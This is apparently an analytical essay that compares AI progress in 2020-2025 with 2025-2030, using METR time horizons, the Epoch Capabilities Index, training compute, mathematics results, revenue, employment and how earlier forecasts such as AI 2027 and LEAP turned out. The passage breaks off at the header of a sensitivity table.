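Naam himself lists the criticism that some real tasks are impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the measured horizon. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on a typical METR curve its horizon for 94% success is only a fifth of its horizon for 80%. If 19% are impossible, the measured horizon falls to about a thirtieth of the 80% horizon. That would account for nearly all of the 33-fold gap Naam finds between the two measures for the same OpenAI models.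 It wouldn't explain why the gap widened between June and October, unless employees were also giving the models a larger share of impossible tasks.

Results on messy work look better in GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task ends in a document or another finished product. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from AI. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the share for the models of 2024. OpenAI was testing its own products among others, and the graders often disagreed. Still, tripling in about a year is fast, especially on work that no program could mark. Future progress on this measure has to look slower, because a share already close to half can only about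 double.

AI has therefore made progress in open-ended work, and GDPval suggests that some of it has been rapid. We don't know whether progress has sped up since 2025.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI's most impressive results so far have been in mathematics. In 2020, GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. That is silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

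People already knew how to solve all of these problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. This sharply limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

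The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

Other results came within weeks. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Many experts had believed that n log n was the best possible. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. This problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace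 and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

These results are better evidence of progress than benchmark scores. The answers can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody knew them. Mathematicians also considered the problems important long before AI could attempt them, so no company chose them to make its product look good. AI solved no open problem of comparable fame between 2020 and 2025. If progress is measured by famous theorems, AI has already made more of it in the 2025–2030 period than in the previous five years.

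AI may not have improved this much in other fields, because mathematics has an unusually good way of checking answers. This helps AI both in training and in searching for a proof. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. After 1,000 independent attempts, it has almost certainly succeeded at least once, and a correct proof can be identified with the proof checker Lean. Now suppose it writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 1% are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The reviewer then accepts 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so more than nine in ten of the accepted proposals are bad. Writing more proposals would produce more good ones, but about the same share of the accepted proposals would be bad.

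Finding a long proof requires some judgment. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful, so someone has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving. For the Riemann hypothesis, some of that judgment was human. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Claude did not supply all of the judgment, it is hard to say how much of its skill would carry over to a field without proofs.

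Other fields have moved much more slowly. Margondai and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index's 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Someone who cares mostly about housework would see little of the progress that mathematicians saw in November.

### Revenue, use and jobs

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful. By his figures, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd thought growth this fast was unlikely to last, because there wasn't enough compute to support it.

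80,000 Hours estimates AI companies' annualized revenue at roughly $100 billion for September 2026, more than four-fifths of it added that year. Revenue has already grown by far more dollars in 2025–2030 than it did in 2020–2025. The earlier period could well stay ahead in percentage growth, because AI companies sold almost nothing in 2020.

The number of users has the same problem. In 2020 hardly anyone outside the industry used a large language model, and by early 2025 hundreds of millions of people did. More than a billion people now use AI. The world has only about eight billion people, so the number of users can't grow even tenfold, although AI could easily gain more new users than it did before 2025.

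Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. Margondai and colleagues report that this was nearly double the personal computer's adoption rate three years after its introduction. But trying a chatbot takes much less effort than changing how one works. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, reports that 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

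Census Bureau figures in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do.

Profits show little sign of an acceleration. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. But the share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company that saved $10,000 last year and $10 million this year counts the same in both surveys. A flat share means the benefits aren't spreading to more companies, but they could still be growing at the ones that already had them.

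Employment has changed even less. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, from HRD America, puts American unemployment at 4.0%. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million total U.S. layoffs in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI may have created more jobs so far than companies say AI has eliminated.

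Neither number includes people whom companies decided not to hire. Companies also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or to avoid mentioning AI. Goldman does see AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Someone who judged AI only by national employment would find almost no progress in 2020–2025 and only slightly more since then.

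### Why effects can lag behind capabilities

Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they use clinical trials as an example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test and approve it. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would only reduce it to eight. If discovery were ten times as fast and regulators and companies also halved the time for testing and approval, the total would be 4.4 years, so reforming clinical trials could save more time than any further improvement in AI.

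For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues object to treating such limits as the end of the discussion. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing, and how regulators would have to change. They also point out that people sometimes resist a technology that works, and give as examples the opposition to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

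These delays matter for any comparison that ends in 2030. At the speeds in the example, a drug that AI helped to discover in 2026 would reach patients in 2034. It would count as AI progress in 2025–2030 if we measure what AI can do, but not if we measure patients' health.

The main reply is that AI may spread much faster than earlier technologies because it is cheap and needs little new equipment. To benefit from electricity, factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their machines. A coding agent runs on the computers a company already has, reads the same instructions as its staff, and can do some of the work of connecting itself to other software, and more of it as agents improve. Companies also have a large financial incentive to use these agents. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools can do for $0.30 a task that takes a person an hour and costs $30.

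That hundredfold difference leaves out most of the cost of adoption. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes explaining the task and checking the result, which costs $7.50 at the same wage. Each task then costs $7.80 in total, and the saving is a little under fourfold. If the AI also fails one time in five and a person has to redo the work, the average cost rises to $13.80 and the saving falls to just over twofold. That is still a good reason to adopt AI, but it justifies reorganizing a company around AI much less than a hundredfold saving would.

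Better AI would fail less often, and automatic checks would save much of the time people spend reviewing its work. Software companies already had tests that could catch many of AI's mistakes, which helps explain why they have adopted it so quickly. A law firm still has to pay a lawyer to read the contract.

People also have to learn how to work with AI. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which simply combining people with AI often produced worse results than the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but a company that buys good AI can easily use it badly.

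The evidence from software supports the reply and the flat profit figures support Kapoor and colleagues, but both can be right about different industries. Adoption should be fastest where mistakes are easy to catch and no regulator has to give permission.

A simple calculation shows how capabilities and effects can come apart. Suppose that AI could do none of a country's office work in 2020 and 10% of it in 2025, and that by 2025 organizations had handed over 5% of what AI could do. AI was then doing 0.5% of the work. Here are two possible outcomes for 2030, with invented numbers:

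| | Work AI could do | Share of that work handed to AI | Work AI actually does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2030, faster capability growth and slow adoption | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 2030, steady capability growth and fast adoption | 20% | 40% | 8% |

In the middle row, capability rises 10 percentage points in the earlier period and 30 in the later one, so its pace triples. Yet people still do 90% of the work that AI could do. Someone who expects this outcome can say, without contradiction, that AI is improving faster than ever and that its effects lag far behind its capability.

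In the bottom row, capability rises by the same 10 points in each period, but AI ends up doing twice as much work as in the middle row because organizations have had time to adopt it. In both rows, AI's share of the work grows much more in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025, when it rose from zero to 0.5%. Because AI use started so low, its effects could grow faster in the later period even if the models improved more slowly.

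## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue. The boldest public predictions have mostly overestimated progress, and AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress. So before adjusting a forecast for 2030 up or down, it helps to know who made it and what it measures.

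### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd's October 2026 review scores forecasts of AI progress by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting other things, mostly in geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the word for the top 2% of entrants in a US intelligence research agency's tournament and for the most accurate users of a public forecasting site. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks people would have done pretty well by assuming that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

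Several of the forecasts come from that panel, known as LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
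| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

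Todd's six-hour forecast could still come true. METR's 27-hour horizon from November is for 50% success, which by the usual ratio corresponds to 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median for all the frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

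LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon again in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

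The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the experts' median date leaves at least three years for them. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other. Still, a forecaster who expects progress to slow that sharply and that soon needs a reason, and most of the limits on compute arrive later.

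Almost all forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The experts on LEAP were less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

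Todd blames two errors for most of his misses. The first was expecting the trend to fall back towards its older rate. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Over 18 months, a seven-month doubling time gives sixfold growth and a four-month one gives 23-fold. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about 12-fold, or about half what the faster trend gives. The hedge was reasonable at the time, but AI stayed on the faster trend.

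His second error was to treat percentage scores as linear. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. But using the right scale wouldn't have been enough to predict the FrontierMath results. AI went from 40% to 94% in about nine months, a gain of 3.2 in log-odds, which is as large as going from 4% to 50%.

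Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The first error probably explains many other people's misses too, which makes the record weaker evidence than it looks. If twenty forecasters all assumed the old trend would return, their twenty misses come from the same mistaken assumption and don't show that forecasts for 2028 will also be too low.

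### Predictions that were too bold

*2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection on LessWrong, gives the opposite impression. It grades 12 predictions about 2025. By its verdicts, nine overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, and two were at least partly right. For example, Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which the collection marks as false in the relevant sense. Someone else predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of the year, but the high score the collection cites is 37.2%.

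The collection's author points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. This could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 100 people forecast a test score, with guesses spread evenly from 20% to 60%, and the true score is 40%. The average guess is correct, but if only the guesses above 55% get attention, all the remembered predictions will be too high.

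Marking predictions true or false also hides how far off they were. One of the 12 gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. They didn't, but AI solved one within nine months of the deadline. The median researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was off by about 28 years.

### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

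This pace multiplier is the time the scenario took to reach some level divided by the time the world took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, after a little over two months. OpenAI actually reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is roughly 0.4.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which mostly grew as predicted, so *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* averages within each category first and then across categories. This gives 58% to 66%, while a plain average of all 15 gives 75% and their median is 84%. The category method seems better for judging AI's abilities, because the authors are much less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much compute there will be.

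The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. In the scenario, the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

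Some scores depend on the version of the forecast used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the authors had overestimated this speedup at the start of the scenario. Their later estimates rose about as steeply as they had predicted, but from a lower level. The score therefore combines the wrong starting point with any error in how fast they expected the speedup to increase, and only the second kind of error would keep growing.

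Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and got 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the disappointing benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and some compute forecasts that had gone well, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress.

The AI Futures Project turns a multiplier into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by it. The period from April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 1.75 years. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 2.33 years, so AI would take over coding in mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. This assumes the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, which pushed their dates back by several months to a year.

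AI progress can also fall behind *AI 2027* and still be ahead of what its authors expected. Todd describes the scenario as their most likely single path, while their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than the one in the calculation above, was 2030. Reaching that stage at the start of 2030 would take only 37% of the scenario's pace (1.75/4.75). At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be behind the scenario but well ahead of Lifland's median. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the group's model at the time, because he distrusted such models and worried about data shortages. He moved to an earlier date in November.

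### The forecasters who were mostly right

In a survey that closed in early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the following year. Epoch AI later compared their medians with the results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
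| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, the survey respondents forecast 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd forecast 32% months later, for a date a year further away. The difference is probably due to who took the survey. Most respondents heard about it through the AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress closely. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably among the most optimistic people about AI's near-term abilities, and their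 benchmark forecasts were about right on average.

That doesn't prove them right about 2030. Respondents who expected machines to match people by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores accurately and still misjudge how much those scores matter.

Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. That figure was $4.7 billion and included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes around 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

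AI Futures Project staff also did well in this survey. Those who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Where they did badly, they had mostly expected faster progress than occurred on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. So a group can publish a scenario that runs too fast and still forecast better than most people when asked for its best guess on each question.

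### Easy questions and hard ones

The type of question explains much of the remaining disagreement. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on the site Metaculus found that people had underestimated benchmark results but overestimated compute, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees a similar divide in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't.

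*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, an outcome that depended on companies' choices as well as on technology.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August 13. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, and AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

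Overall, Cotra felt that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, but logistics and video were roughly on track. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She therefore didn't automatically raise her forecasts for more extreme events, such as AI becoming more valuable to a leading company than all its technical staff.

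Superforecasters don't always do worse than experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that the two groups made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Todd's ranking may apply only to AI, during a period when it was especially useful to know the latest trend.

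### The chance of a threefold acceleration

None of these results tests the forecast that could matter most for 2030, whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of this question with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

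This is a very demanding test. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier years, it grew a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. Both groups thought that better post-training, such as reinforcement learning, was the part most likely to speed up that much, and that growth in physical compute was unlikely to do so.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. High scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have had little effect on the forecasts, because many forecasters already expected those scores by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human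 researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

The sample was tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants may have misunderstood the question. The participants answered more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Given that estimate, the superforecasters' 8% now looks too low, though doubling the pace at one company falls far short of tripling it across the field.

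The two years must also end before 2029, so the latest period that counts begins in January 2027. If the pace of progress tripled only from 2028 onwards, the answer would be no, even though AI would improve much more over 2025–2030 as a result. AI could also improve much faster in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025 without its pace ever tripling. An 8% to 20% chance of a threefold acceleration is therefore weak evidence against a smaller acceleration.

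### Adjusting a forecast

The record suggests several corrections to a forecast for the rest of the decade:

- Replace the starting figure with the latest one. The revenue forecasts for 2025 show how much an old number can cost, and LEAP's forecast of the time horizon was almost out of date before the survey closed.
- Extend the recent trend unless there is a specific reason for it to end, such as a shortage of money or chips. Show the older trend as the low case, and don't average the two and call the result a best guess.
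- Convert percentage scores to log-odds before extending them. Near the top, also check how many questions have wrong answer keys.
- Delay what company leaders promise. By Todd's rule, something they expect in a year should take one to three years. His evidence comes from short forecasts, so this is much less reliable for a promise about 2030.
- Move forecasts for clearly specified tasks earlier if they come from a general panel of experts or superforecasters. At Cotra's 30% to 50%, a milestone two years away would arrive in 16 to 18 months. For weddings, elections and hospital procedures, leave the date alone.
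- Don't correct a forecast that its author has already corrected. Todd changed his method in 2025, and between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040.
- Give little weight to exact dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and that rewording the same question can shift it by 10 to 15 years.

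## A worked comparison of the two periods

AI test scores will almost certainly improve more in 2025–2030 than they did in 2020–2025, unless progress soon slows a lot. Training compute will probably grow as much as it did in the earlier period, or slightly less. The calculations below compare March 2020–March 2025 with March 2025–March 2030. March 2025 is a convenient boundary because the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour.

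### The break-even pace

Part of the later period is already over, so we can calculate how slow progress could become from now on with the later period still matching the earlier one. Call this the break-even pace. For time horizons, let N be the number of doublings in the earlier period, D the doublings since then and M the months left. If the horizon doubles every d months from now on, it will double another M/d times. The two periods are equal when D + M/d = N, so:

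d = M / (N − D)

At one doubling every seven months, the earlier period had about 8.6 doublings. From March 2025 to November 2026, the best horizon rose from 1 hour to 27 hours, which is 4.8 doublings. The later period has 40 months left, so the break-even doubling time is 40/(8.6 − 4.8), or about 10.5 months. Kinniment and colleagues found a recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The pace could fall to about a third of that recent level and the later period would still match the earlier one.

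Measured in hours, the horizon grew about 380-fold in the earlier period. To match that growth in the later period, it would have to reach about 380 hours, or nine to ten working weeks. At the recent pace, it would reach that length in January 2028.

This calculation is easy to repeat with new data. If METR reports a horizon of 60 hours in June 2027, D is 5.9 and M is 33, so the break-even doubling time is about 12 months. The break-even time gets longer as long as the actual doubling time is shorter than it. If D exceeds N, the later period has already surpassed the earlier one.

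### Using METR's measured values

The 8.6 doublings come from a fitted trend, and METR's individual measurements give a higher number. *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's early results, lists GPT-2, still the best model in March 2020, at 2.4 seconds. Going from 2.4 seconds to one hour takes 10.6 doublings, which shortens the break-even doubling time to 6.9 months. If AI returned to its old pace of one doubling every seven months, the later period would then only match the earlier one.

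Ideally, all the measurements would come from the same tasks. METR's original set covers models from 2019 to November 2025. On those tasks, the horizon rose from 2.4 seconds to 56 minutes in the earlier period (10.5 doublings), then to 4.8 hours by November 2025 (2.4 more). To match the earlier period's total, it would have to double every 6.4 months on average over the remaining 52 months. It had been doubling every 3.8 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

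Updating the calculation means mixing task sets, which can change the result by a doubling or two. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the measured gap between one version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew by 1.9 doublings, although neither model had changed.

The newest task set causes a similar problem. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of roughly 17 hours on the revised tasks in the spring of 2026, and the best model had a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks in November. Taken at face value, these figures imply only 0.7 doublings in seven months, or one every 10.5 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown from 17 hours to about 65.

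Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows the same discrepancy. According to Planned Obsolescence, her January median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which she soon came to think was too low. The November figure of 27 hours is barely above that median.

METR considers figures above 16 hours on the revised tasks unreliable. The new tasks are also probably harder for AI than the old ones. If so, D is too low and the later period is further ahead than these calculations suggest. But a real slowdown since the spring would produce the same numbers. The main evidence against a slowdown is the 3.6-month trend METR found on the new tasks alone.

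If a mismatch made only the 27-hour figure wrong, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (the largest error ErnestScribbler considered), the break-even doubling time would be between 5.7 and 8.7 months. This range uses the higher count of 10.6 doublings for the earlier period. Even 5.7 months is much slower than the recent pace.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the ECI, the break-even pace is the number of points still needed divided by the years left. The starting score is uncertain because Epoch AI has no usable series for 2020. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. If the earlier rate also applied back to March 2020, the total gain by March 2025 was about 46 points, from 49 months at 8 points a year and 11 months at 15.

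The best score was 142 in March 2025 and 154 in November 2025. Matching the earlier period would have taken another 34 points in the remaining 4.3 years, or 7.9 a year, which is almost exactly the old pace.

If the index then rose 15 points in the following year, it had gained 27 points by November 2026, and the break-even pace is now 5.7 points a year. The 15-point rise is an assumption, but probably a cautious one, since METR estimated a 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers. For Anthropic's models alone, dprkay reads the recent slope as 29 points a year.

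The uncertainty about early models matters more. The interval for GLaM, the best model of December 2021, runs from 89 to 116, so the earlier period's gain is between 40 and 67 points, and the break-even pace is between 3.9 and 12 points a year. The later period would still have the larger gain at 15 points a year, but not if the pace fell back to 8 and the break-even pace were 12. Any update to these figures should take every score from the same version of the index.

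### Training compute

Compute multiplies, so its break-even pace is an annual growth factor:

g = (R / G)^(1/T)

Training compute grew about 1,000-fold in the earlier period, from about 3×10^23 operations for GPT-3 to about 3×10^26 for Grok 3. Nesov estimates 1.3×10^27 for the largest model of 2026, about 4.3 times as much as Grok 3. To match the earlier period's growth, compute has to grow 5.1-fold a year over the remaining 3.33 years. It has grown only about 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

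The later period is slightly behind on compute but well ahead on the time horizon. Both can be true because better algorithms and training methods also lengthen time horizons. Compute grew only about 2.3-fold a year between Grok 3 and November 2026, by Nesov's estimate, yet time horizons were growing about as fast as they ever have during that time.

Better algorithms could also make up the shortfall. Epoch AI projects about 10^29 operations by 2030, a third of what it would take to match the earlier period. Effective compute would still grow as much as it did then if algorithmic efficiency rose 4.2-fold a year for the next 40 months, instead of the usual threefold. That is about 30% faster on a logarithmic scale. METR estimates that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by more than that, though the estimate covers only one company.

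The compute result deserves much less weight than the other two, because Nesov's figure for 2026 is an educated guess. If his 2025 estimate of 4×10^27 operations was right after all, the break-even growth rate falls to 3.7-fold a year, and the long-run trend is enough for the later period to surpass the earlier one.

### Three paths to March 2030

Each path makes one assumption about what happens after November 2026:

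- **Slower:** the time horizon and the ECI go back to their old pace (a doubling every seven months and 8 points a year), and the largest training run reaches 10^29 operations.
- **Unchanged:** the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the ECI gains 15 points a year and compute grows at its long-run rate of 4.4-fold a year.
- **Faster:** the horizon and the ECI move 1.4 times as fast as on the unchanged path, and compute grows fivefold a year.

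| Measure | Earlier period | Later period so far | Break-even pace | Slower | Unchanged | Faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% time horizon, in doublings | 8.6 by the trend, 10.6 by METR's values | 4.8 | One every 10.5 or 6.9 months | 10.5 | 15.9 | 20.3 |
| ECI, in points | About 46 | About 27 | 5.7 a year | 54 | 77 | 97 |
| Training compute | 1,000-fold | About 4.3-fold | 5.1-fold a year | 330-fold | 600-fold | 930-fold |

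The slower path for time horizons is close to what *METR Time Horizons* predicts. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Even on this path, the later period matches or exceeds the earlier one. Lifland and colleagues would probably find the faster path too slow, since they expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

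The horizons at the end of these paths are hard to take literally. On the unchanged path, the best model of March 2030 has a horizon of about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. METR has no tasks close to that long, and few people have completed one. The comparison could be settled much earlier, at a horizon of 380 hours by the trend or 1,500 hours by METR's values, but measuring even those horizons would require far longer tasks than METR has now.

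Ho and colleagues reached a similar forecast with a different method. They extended their capability scale to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That is about 2,900 hours if a week means 168 hours, as their formula suggests. The unchanged path gives about 2,300 hours for the same month. Both forecasts assume that the fast growth of recent years continues, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will.

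### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the time horizon result depends on the choices behind it. The last two columns give the total number of doublings in the later period if the doubling time returns to seven months or stays at 3.6 months.

| Change | Earlier period | Break-even doubling time | Total at 7 months | Total at 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
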